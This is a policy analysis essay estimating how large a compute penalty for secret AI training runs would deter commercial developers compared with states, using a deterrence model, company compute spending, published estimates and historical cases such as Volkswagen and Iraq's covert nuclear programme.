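# How large a compute penalty deters states compared with commercial AI developers

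## How a company or a government would weigh a hidden training run

A compute penalty is the extra computing power that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) needs to train a model in secret instead of in the open. It matters to people drafting AI laws and treaties because no inspection system will catch every violation, but a rule may still hold if the gain from breaking it in secret does not justify the extra computing power. The penalty needed to deter a government may differ from the one needed to deter a company. A commercial developer trains models to earn revenue and answers to investors, customers and courts. A state programme, meaning AI development that a government orders or protects, may serve military or diplomatic ends and can draw on a national budget. Treaty drafters therefore can do little with an estimate of the penalty until they know whether a twofold, fivefold or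 tenfold penalty would stop a company, and whether it would stop a government.

### Training runs and the rules that count compute

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and use an algorithm to correct the numbers whenever the network makes a mistake. The first stage uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

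Compute is the computing work that those chips do, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or in chip-hours. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips.

Several laws use compute thresholds to single out models for extra scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings additional obligations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that order as revoked. A California law of September 2025 uses the same 10²⁶ figure and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The largest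 runs probably passed that threshold in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Proposed treaties would set much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken the ban. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That is the AI computing capacity of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

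Compute plays this role partly because the total used in training has proved to be an indicator of a model's capability, as Shavit (2023) noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI chips. It is also easier to count than the other inputs to a large run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explained in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has too many ordinary uses for a surge in demand to prove much, while data and algorithms take up almost no space. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few other activities do.

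The size of a training run is only a rough proxy for its risk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call it only "sometimes a proxy". Better algorithms raise what a given amount of compute can achieve, so a fixed threshold covers a different class of model each year. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, which they give as a reason for setting their limits low.

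A threshold also needs verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping to agreed rules. Existing law provides little of this. The European, American and British approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical check behind any of them. Baker and colleagues distinguish verification from enforcement, which is how the other parties respond to a violation they have found. Both matter for deterrence because an evader (a company or state that trains a model in secret to escape a rule) has to estimate the chance of discovery and its consequences.

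### How hiding a run wastes compute

The efficient way to train a large model is to link thousands of specialised chips with fast connections and run them for months. Shavit observes that this leaves a large physical and logistical footprint, and that developers who try to do without such chips train much less efficiently. The changes an evader makes to hide a run tend to move it away from the fastest arrangement, so the chips do less training per hour.

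The compute penalty, k, measures this waste as the compute a hidden run needs divided by the compute an open run would need for the same result, so k = 5 means the hidden run needs five times as much. Chip-hours measure the waste better than FLOP because a slowed chip performs fewer operations, but the evader still has to own, house and power it.

Technical papers usually report a loss of speed instead. If hiding a run removes a share p of its training speed, the remaining speed is 1 − p of the open rate, and the same chips must work 1/(1 − p) times as long:

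k = 1/(1 − p)

A loss of 50% gives k = 2, a loss of 80% gives k = 5 and a loss of 90% gives k = 10. k rises steeply at high losses, doubling between 80% and 90%. An evader can make up for the loss by training for longer or by using more chips. At k = 5, the three-month run on 30,000 chips would take about 16 months with the same number of chips, or would need 150,000 chips to finish in three months.

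Papers measure slowdown in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) defines its throughput penalty as the share of training speed lost, which is p. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) measures the extra time per unit of training data, which is k − 1. A run at half speed therefore scores 50% on the first measure and 100% on the second, and a run at a tenth of full speed scores 90% and 900%. Published measurements of p between 28% and 69% correspond to k between about 1.4 and 3.2.

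### A rule for the choice

Economists have long modelled law-breaking as a choice under risk. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders need not have unusual motives, but what they stand to gain and lose differs from other people. The same formula can therefore describe a company and a government, with different values for each.

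Let V be the value of the hidden model to the evader and C the cost of training it openly. Let q be the detection probability, in the strict sense of the chance that others discover the violation early enough to answer it, and let L be the loss that the evader then suffers. Let U be the value of complying, after whatever compliance costs. An evader that cares only about the expected result hides the run if

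(1 − q)V − qL − kC > U

The first term is the prize, weighted by the chance of keeping it. The second is the expected loss from discovery. The evader pays kC in either case. Solving for k gives the largest penalty that it would tolerate:

largest tolerable k = ((1 − q)V − qL − U)/C

If this value is below 1, the evader would not hide the run even if secrecy wasted no compute. If it is above 1, subtracting 1 and multiplying by C gives the evader's willingness to pay for secrecy, which is the most it would spend beyond the cost of an open run.

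The right value for q is the one on the evader's best route. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational violator will target the part of a verification system where discovery is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. They add that this holds only if the cost of that route does not push the violator towards a riskier one. k matters here because it affects that cost.

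### Two worked examples

The numbers that follow are invented, in billions of dollars, and serve only to show how the rule behaves.

In this example, an open training run costs a company C = $1 billion. A hidden model would bring it V = $6 billion if undetected, discovery would cost it L = $10 billion in fines, lost customers and lawsuits, and complying is worth U = $3 billion. If the probability of detection is q, the largest compute penalty the company would tolerate, as a multiple of the open run's cost, is k = 6(1 − q) − 10q − 3 = 3 − 16q. With no risk of detection, it would accept a twofold penalty but refuse a fivefold one, and it would pay up to $2 billion extra for secrecy. At q = 12.5%, the largest tolerable k falls to 1, so the company complies whatever the penalty.

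A state might face the same C = 1, with V = 200, L = 100 and U = 50. The largest penalty it would tolerate is then 200(1 − q) − 100q − 50, or 150 − 300q. With no risk of detection, it would accept a penalty of up to 150, far above any multiple under discussion. Deterring it at k = 1 requires a detection probability of about 50%, and raising k to 10 lowers this only to about 47%.

| Compute penalty k | Detection probability that deters the company | Detection probability that deters the state |
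|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 49.3% |
| 5 | none needed | 48.3% |
| 10 | none needed | 46.7% |

Raising k affects the company more than the state because the state's stakes are much larger relative to the cost of the run. Each unit added to k lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence by C/(V + L), which is 1/16 (about six percentage points) for the company and 1/300 (a third of a percentage point) for the state.

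The same ratio also shows how much extra compute an evader would accept for a quieter method. To cut its risk of discovery by one percentage point, the invented state would add 3 to k, and the invented company only 0.16. So if a slower and more discreet method exists, a state with these stakes will probably take it. The company may find that method too expensive and either run the greater risk or give up the plan. A measured penalty therefore has to be judged together with the method's effect on q, the risk of discovery. For example, this state would accept a method with k = 10 that lowers q by four points, because it would add up to 12 to k for that reduction and the method adds only nine.

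A government is insensitive to the penalty when the gap between V and U is large, not simply because it is a state. If the hidden model were worth 54 instead of 200 and U stayed at 50, the state would be as rich as before and have just as much to lose, but cheating would gain it only 4 before costs. A fivefold penalty would then deter it even with no risk of detection, and at k = 1 a detection probability of about 2% would be enough. An agreement can narrow the gap by raising U and lowering V. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if it removes more of the shared danger, since leaving it then means giving up more security, and that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

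*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a US–China style pause and compares what a country gets from complying, from advancing in secret without a response from its rival, and from advancing in secret and having the rival restart in response. In the worked example, these are worth 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0 on an arbitrary scale. If q is the probability of detection, a secret advance is worth more than complying only when (1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0 exceeds 2.5, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter it. This is lower than the probability required in the invented state example, even though discovery does less harm here, returning the country to an open race and ruining nothing, because successful cheating is worth only a little more than compliance.

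Gan's model has no compute penalty, but one can be added. The payoff of 3.2 from an undetected advance already subtracts a development cost of 0.8. If secrecy doubled that cost, the payoff would fall to 2.4, below the 2.5 from complying, and the country would have no reason to cheat even without monitoring. The comparison is loose because the 0.8 covers a whole development programme, and a penalty might apply to only part of it. Still, a government with these payoffs behaves like the invented company. Gan assumes the payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control behind them. The inputs to the invented examples are also assumed, so the examples show how the answer depends on the inputs but not what those inputs are for any real company or government.

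### What the rule leaves out

The rule prices everything in money, but an evader may run out of hidden compute (AI chips kept outside declared and monitored sites) before it runs out of money. A state willing to pay for ten times the chip-hours may be unable to get them, and would then have to settle for a smaller model with a lower V.

It also counts the full cost of the run against the evader. But if the evader has already paid for the chips, the relevant cost is the value of whatever else those chips could have earned or done, which may be well below their purchase price.

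The variables k and q are also not really independent. An evader that absorbs a penalty by training for 16 months instead of three gives inspectors, informants and intelligence services more time to notice, so the penalty can deter even an evader that doesn't care about the expense.

For a government, L is the hardest input to determine in advance. Shavit notes that regulators can bring civil and criminal penalties against a company that breaks domestic rules. When a state breaks an international agreement, the penalty depends on how other governments choose to respond, and the options Baker and colleagues list, from sanctions to cyber or physical attacks, harm both sides. A state that doubts its rivals would accept that harm to themselves will assign L a low value, whatever the treaty provides.

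## The view that added cost deters companies

The decision rule is easier to apply to a company than to a government, because some of the company's figures are public. Those figures mostly support the view that a compute penalty of two to ten times would stop a commercial developer under today's laws. Compute is already the developer's largest expense, and if it trained in secret, it would compete with rivals that train openly and avoid the penalty. The view is much weaker if the law forbids a training run rather than requiring the developer to report it.

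### What a penalty adds to the compute bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. A full year at that rate would cost about $22 billion. According to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, told a court in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is more than twice Anthropic's annual rate, and up from about $30 million in 2017.

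Multiplying these totals by k gives only an upper limit on the bill, because some of the computing answers customers' requests, which a developer has no reason to hide. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total for the first half of the year, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, but doesn't split it between training and serving customers. If a share s of the computing goes to hidden runs, the bill grows by a factor of 1 + s(k − 1). The table shows the upper limit and the result for an assumed s of one-tenth.

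| Yearly compute bill | Open | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, everything hidden | $50bn | $100bn | $250bn | $500bn |
| OpenAI, one-tenth hidden | $50bn | $55bn | $70bn | $95bn |
| Anthropic, everything hidden | $22bn | $45bn | $112bn | $224bn |
| Anthropic, one-tenth hidden | $22bn | $25bn | $31bn | $43bn |

Even the smaller cost increases are large relative to profits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter, or just over $7 billion a year at that rate. Hiding a tenth of its computing would cost Anthropic an extra $2.2 billion a year at a twofold penalty (k = 2) and $9 billion at a fivefold penalty (k = 5), which is more than the annual profit.

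OpenAI already loses money, so outside investors or lenders would probably have to fund any compute penalty on top of its existing losses. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) draws on audited documents and puts the overall loss for the year at about $38.5 billion. The company is on track to burn another $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026).

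Companies of this size could still pay the penalty. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, and a tenfold penalty would add $9 billion to the cost of a $1 billion run. The argument for deterrence is that the company would earn more by spending that money on open training.

### Rivals and investors

A developer with a fivefold compute penalty gets a fifth of the useful training that a rival gets for the same money. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a twofold penalty puts the secretive company about five months behind an equally rich competitor, a fivefold penalty a year behind, and a tenfold penalty about 17 months behind. Customers can move to a better model within weeks, so even a five-month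 delay would lose the company significant revenue.

Companies' building plans suggest that they care about such losses. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that developers keep pushing for giant data centres even though it is hard to find enough electricity for them, presumably because spreading the work out would waste too much. The same article also gives some evidence against the view, citing the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. This suggests that when electricity is scarce in any one place, companies accept less efficiency and spend heavily to make a spread-out system work. A legal limit could lead them to do the same.

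Investors are a second source of pressure. Anthropic reports that it earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter, a ratio it calls compute efficiency. Hiding a tenth of its computing at k = 5 would lower that ratio to about 1.5, and analysts, who already compare AI spending with revenue, would ask why. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in three companies that rent out AI data centres fell more than 30% in October 2026 amid such comparisons. A company that gave a false explanation would be committing securities fraud as well as breaking AI rules.

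This pressure has limits, though. OpenAI showed investors a compute plan of about $600 billion in February 2026 and one of $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Projected cash burn improved over the same period, which gave investors some reason to accept the larger plan. But a modest hidden run may go unnoticed in an industry whose plans can grow by 43% in five months. Shareholders may also lack the votes to stop one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company of the co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with the power to elect most of the board. Public shareholders who disliked a decision could sell their shares, but on most matters they could not block it by voting.

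### Why a reporting duty is hardly worth evading

The case for deterrence is strongest where the law only asks for disclosure. A company that obeys such a law still trains its model and still sells it. Let c be the cost of complying. With the symbols of the decision rule, the value of complying is then V − C − c, and putting this in place of U leaves a simple condition. The company hides the run only if

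(k − 1)C + q(V + L) < c

The left side is the extra compute plus the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the cost of the paperwork. If a run costs $1 billion and the paperwork costs $20 million (an invented figure), the company would accept a penalty of at most 1.02, even with no risk of discovery. A twofold penalty would add $1 billion, which is 50 times the added cost needed to deter the company.

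This result is weaker if c includes more kinds of cost. A reporting duty may require a company to reveal trade secrets, or to finish safety tests before it can release a model. If the tests delay a product by three months, the company could lose more revenue than it spent on the training run, and the duty would start to resemble a temporary ban. California's law mainly requires transparency and incident reports, so c should stay small there. The EU AI Act also requires safety evaluations for the largest models, which could raise c.

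### Published estimates of the penalty

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled the hardware that a well-funded developer would need to exceed the main legal and proposed thresholds without declaring it. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. It would cost $31 million for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for California's threshold of 10²⁶.

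One can calculate the compute penalty k from two efficiency factors in Rahman's table of results, though the paper does not state k itself. One factor covers the training work lost to the hidden arrangement. The other is a quality adjustment for models that are too small for the compute spent on them. Dividing 1 by the product of the two factors gives k.

| Threshold passed | Hardware cost | k from both factors | k without the quality adjustment |
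|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 12 | 2.5 |

At 10²⁶ FLOP, almost all of the penalty comes from the quality adjustment. Rahman considers this adjustment too pessimistic for models trained moderately past the most efficient amount, because developers do this deliberately to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Correcting for this might lower the 4.3 in the middle row, where the modelled run exceeds the efficient amount by a factor of seven, but it would have little effect on the 12 in the bottom row, where the factor is 51.

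The penalty also does not rise steadily with scale. In the same table, k is about 11 for a run the size of GPT-4, 20 for Llama 3.1-405B and 8 for GPT-5, all between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman chose each arrangement for the lowest hardware cost, not the lowest waste, and a developer that cared more about model quality might find a better one.

However, the figure of 12 probably understates the added cost to a company, because it is based on operations rather than chip-hours. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, compute increases tenfold but the modelled hardware cost rises about 124-fold. Rahman estimates that hidden hardware at 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as an ordinary cluster. If the price of an ordinary cluster grows in line with compute, hidden hardware at 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 37 times as much as an ordinary cluster with the same compute. This rough calculation suggests that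 the step from Europe's threshold to California's is a much bigger deterrent than the two efficiency factors imply.

All these numbers depend on extrapolation. The largest published run of the relevant kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments on models with up to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger. Rahman considers the finding that hidden runs can pass the thresholds robust, but the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. The paper also assumes that the developer has all the training data it wants.

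For a company, the most important assumption is how long the run can take. Rahman allows the hidden run about two years, reasoning that a strict treaty would slow everyone's progress. In today's market, the paper puts the useful limit at about four and a half months, because a longer run will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Doing the same work in that time would take more than five times as much hardware, even at the same efficiency. The cost would rise to about $165 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and about $20 billion for 10²⁶, the latter close to a year of Anthropic's compute spending. Rahman still expects that six-month runs could pass the thresholds, so the shorter limit affects cost more than feasibility.

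Other estimates fall within the same broad range. An Epoch AI article extrapolates a measured 1.5-fold loss at small scale to a very large scale, which gives a penalty of about sixfold. The article calls this projection naive and adds that frontier companies are unlikely to accept such a loss because they can afford more efficient data centres.

The measured throughput losses quoted earlier, equivalent to a k of little more than 3 at worst, come from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. The experiments measured the fine-tuning of existing models with 4 to 21 billion parameters on a single Nvidia H200 chip, so they provide limited evidence about a run on 30,000 chips. The worst published loss was 69% for the smallest model and 48%, or a k of about 1.9, for the largest. The penalty may shrink as models grow, but the largest model also had a different internal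 design. The disguises that caused these losses did not reliably hide training. For three of the four tested, a detector with no prior exposure to the disguise still recognised training at least 99% of the time.

### Unviable for whom

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) studies how well a monitor can recognise training from a chip's own readings, such as power and temperature. It concludes that an evader would still face a physical cost that is economically "unviable at frontier scale". The paper gives no figure for this cost, and the conclusion holds only if the chips contain safeguards that stop their owner from falsifying the readings.

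The view that added cost deters evasion is reasonable for an evader who wants to make money. Rahman and Tajdari compare the problem with covert cryptocurrency mining, where an earlier study predicted that miners could escape detection by restricting their operations, which would reduce their profits. Once concealment costs more than the mining earns, a miner has no reason to continue. A developer renting chips from a cloud company, one of the evaders they consider, is in much the same position, because a run that takes five times as many chip-hours costs five times as much. For an evader that wants the model for some reason other than revenue, "unviable" has no clear meaning unless we know what the model is worth to that evader.

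Some companies could also afford the added cost. Rahman's estimate of $31 million in hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP equals about half a day of Anthropic's compute spending and less than six hours of OpenAI's. Even $3.8 billion equals only about nine weeks of compute spending for Anthropic and four for OpenAI. A start-up could not raise that much without attracting attention, so at the top threshold the penalty is more likely to exclude small companies than large ones. Large companies are easier to monitor. Transformer reports research finding that only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for frontier models.

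Rahman's own paper makes this claim less confidently than the one with Tajdari. It calls the added cost "economically unpalatable" at present, but says developers may pay it if regulation stands in their way. Although one paper assumes monitored chips and the other undeclared ones, the judgement in Rahman's own paper is more useful because it makes a company's decision depend on what the law prevents it from doing.

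### How a ban changes the calculation

Under a ban, a company that complies does not get the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a run costs $1 billion, that the resulting model would be worth $20 billion to the company, and that its business without the model is worth $10 billion. If it faced no risk of discovery, the company would tolerate a penalty of up to (20 − 10)/1 = 10. Under the reporting duty described earlier, the same company, with the same wealth and scruples, would refuse any penalty above 1.02 for the same model.

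A ban can also put a secretive company ahead of its rivals, whereas the penalty would put it behind if everyone could train openly. If the law limits open runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a company that can pay for 10²⁶ FLOP of hidden computing at k = 5 gets the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 20 times what its law-abiding competitors may use, down from 100 times without the penalty. Buyers of smuggled AI chips similarly accept higher prices when export controls block cheaper legal purchases.

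How much a company would value that lead depends on what it believes about AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic makes AI that helps build better AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A board that believed this would set V very high and would expect the company to have little future if it complied while others cheated. If the board were confident that the ban also stopped its rivals, it would have much less to fear from complying, and U would rise. A ban therefore needs a smaller penalty when companies trust that their rivals will comply.

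Companies face a limit that states do not, because they make most of their money by selling access to their models. A product far better than its declared training could explain would invite questions from regulators and competitors. A company could keep the model for internal research, but it would then give up or postpone the revenue meant to justify the cost. This lowers V for a company under a ban, perhaps by a lot. Internal use also makes secrecy harder, since the staff who use the model can report it.

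### Fines set against the value of the model

The fines in current law are small compared with these sums. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spends on compute in about 23 minutes and OpenAI in about ten. A company determined to ignore SB 53 would be far better off training openly and risking the fine than buying $3.8 billion of hardware to avoid it. The law probably relies more on the low cost of compliance and the embarrassment of being caught than on the fine.

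The EU AI Act sets a higher maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the maximum would be about $390 million, less than three days of its 2026 compute budget. Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be roughly $50 billion if its fourth quarter matched its third, and its maximum fine would then be about $1.5 billion. European regulators can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and losing European customers could cost a company more than the fine.

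To show how much fines of this size matter, the table gives the detection probability needed to deter the hypothetical company facing a ban. This assumes that the company, if caught, would lose the model and also incur the loss shown.

| Compute penalty k | Loss of $1 million | Loss of $1.5 billion | Loss of $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 5 | 25% | 23% | 9% |
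| 10 | none needed | none needed | none needed |

Replacing California's maximum fine with Europe's lowers the required probability by at most about three percentage points. Increasing the compute penalty from two to five lowers it by about 14 points under either fine. For this company, the compute penalty is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine. The fine deters as much only when the total loss is larger than the value of the model, as in the last column. No AI law sets a fine of that size, though a car company has lost about that much.

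### Volkswagen's emissions cheating

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution to the legal level only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company later admitted to US prosecutors that its engineers had realised they could not design a car that met the American standard and that enough customers would want to buy. The software went into about 11 million cars worldwide.

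German press reports put the cost of a cleaner exhaust system at roughly €300 a car. If Volkswagen avoided that cost on every affected car, it saved about €3.3 billion. This estimate may be too high, because Volkswagen sold many of the cars under looser European limits, or too low, because it leaves out the profit on American sales that the company would have lost if it hadn't cheated.

University researchers measured the excess emissions in road tests in 2013, and US regulators made the violation public in September 2015. Volkswagen lost about a third of its market value within days, and its chief executive resigned. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Buybacks, repairs and settlements cost far more, and by 2020 the company put the total at more than €31 billion (about $35 billion). Since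 the fraud saved €3.3 billion, it was worth the risk financially only if the chance of discovery was below about one in ten.

Volkswagen was a large company with auditors, investors and a famous brand, yet it cheated on technical tests for more than six years, which counts against any claim that such companies do not cheat. The people responsible either thought discovery was very unlikely, badly underestimated the consequences, or cared more about their own sales targets than about the company's long-term interests. A treaty drafter cannot assume that a company will estimate q and L correctly, and an eventual loss of $35 billion does not deter anyone who expects a small fine or none.

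The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence about a company facing a compute penalty. Volkswagen's software cost little to install, and the saving began with the first car sold. In the terms used for AI training, its k was close to 1. A developer hiding a run at k = 5 would need the money for five runs before it had a model to use, and people who control large budgets would have to approve the decision. A compute penalty is also harder to overlook than a possible fine, because the company pays it whether or not anyone discovers the run.

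## The view that governments will pay for secrecy

A fivefold compute penalty costs a government as much as it costs a company, but the government does not have to earn the money back. Taxpayers cover the losses of armies and weapons laboratories every year. Some writers on AI verification conclude that a penalty of two to ten times would stop only evaders who want to make money. If a government believes its ability to defend itself depends on a forbidden model, it can pay the extra cost and wait for the result.

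The claim is usually about "determined" states, and it is true by definition if "determined" just means willing to pay. History is more useful for answering the narrower question of whether governments with a strong motive have accepted penalties of this size before, and what they got for the money.

### The bill beside a national budget

Suppose an open training run costs $3 billion. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence. China announced a defence budget of about $250 billion for 2025, and most outside estimates are higher.

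| Compute penalty k | Cost of the run | Share of a year's US defence spending | Share of China's announced defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3bn | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | $6bn | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 5 | $15bn | 1.5% | 6% |
| 10 | $30bn | 3% | 12% |

Only the 12% looks like a serious strain, and China could spread that cost over time. If the open run takes three months, a run with a tenfold penalty would take two and a half years on the same chips and cost just under 5% of the announced budget each year.

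The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much more a frightened government will spend. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly 0.9% of one year's US output at the time, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The same share of US output today would be about $280 billion, enough to pay for the $3 billion run at a penalty of more than 90. But the United States was then spending over a third of its output on a world war, so the project was a small part of its budget. A peacetime government has less room for spending on that scale.

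A government also has to find the money in a budget that few people can inspect. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year, mostly under classified headings. A run with a twofold compute penalty would take 6% of that, and one with a tenfold penalty would take 28%. A government may therefore be able to afford the penalty easily but still have trouble hiding it in its accounts.

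How long a government will wait for a model depends on what other countries are doing. If a treaty holds the others back, a state that cheats can let a training run continue for years, well beyond the four and a half months that Rahman considers useful in today's market. If its rivals are cheating too, delay makes the model less valuable to the state, as it does for a company.

### Iraq's expensive route to a bomb

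In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons programme and forced it onto a harder, slower technical route. Iraq came to rely mainly on electromagnetic enrichment, which uses large magnets to separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The United States had used this method during the Second World War but gave it up soon afterwards because another method was cheaper.

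Swedish planners estimated how much more it would cost. Sweden considered building its own bomb in the 1950s, and *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) reproduces a secret 1955 study that compared three ways of making three bombs a year. The last column adds ten years of running costs to the construction cost.

| Method | Construction (million kronor) | Running cost per year (million kronor) | Staff | Ten-year total (million kronor) |
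|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 250 | 30 | 600–700 | 550 |
| Uranium, gas diffusion | 275 | 60 | 600–700 | 875 |
| Uranium, electromagnetic | 1,200 | 200 | 2,000 | 3,200 |

Over ten years, the electromagnetic method would have cost Sweden nearly six times as much as plutonium and nearly four times as much as gas diffusion. If those ratios were roughly right for Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government accepted a penalty in the range that treaty drafters are now discussing, while it was fighting a long war against Iran.

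The comparison is rough. The Swedish figures were paper estimates, 26 years old by the time of the attack, and Iraq could not have pursued the plutonium route on the same terms as Sweden. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the destroyed reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. If so, Iraq lost a worse option than the one in the Swedish estimates, and its true penalty was smaller.

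Figures for the Iraqi programme are also uncertain. A commonly cited estimate is about $10 billion and 7,000 staff by the end of the 1980s, but the cost figure in particular may be too high. Braut-Hegghammer describes "gross inefficiencies" but still concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the attack. The electromagnetic plants had contributed little to that progress. By 1991 they had made less than two kilograms of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment far below weapons grade.

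Western intelligence agencies did not learn of them, however, until inspectors entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Force and inspections then ended the effort, which Iraq had continued despite its cost and slow progress. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that one enrichment plant survived the war largely intact, and that an American missile strike in January 1993 significantly curtailed the remaining electromagnetic work.

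The attack raised Iraq's costs but also gave it a reason to pay them. In the decision rule, both k and V, the value of having the weapon, increased. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that an attack can drive a programme underground and that the target may intensify its efforts. A compute penalty might provoke a government in the same way if it comes from an embargo or a bombing campaign, but it should not if it comes from an agreed inspection system.

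### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion of the weapons the treaty would ban. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) summarises Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's research for their history of the programme. The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and violated the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the staff at about 65,000.

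The full cost of the Soviet biological weapons programme is unknown. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) gives an estimate of $35 billion over some 60 years. According to Smithson, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan in 1987 to spend about $1 billion on new agents and production plants. That is about $200 million a year, when Western estimates of Soviet military spending exceeded $200 billion a year. The official who ran Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian branch, considered biological weapons very cheap compared with other arms. The Soviet government was therefore paying for something it could easily afford, and a hidden training run would look similarly affordable to a superpower.

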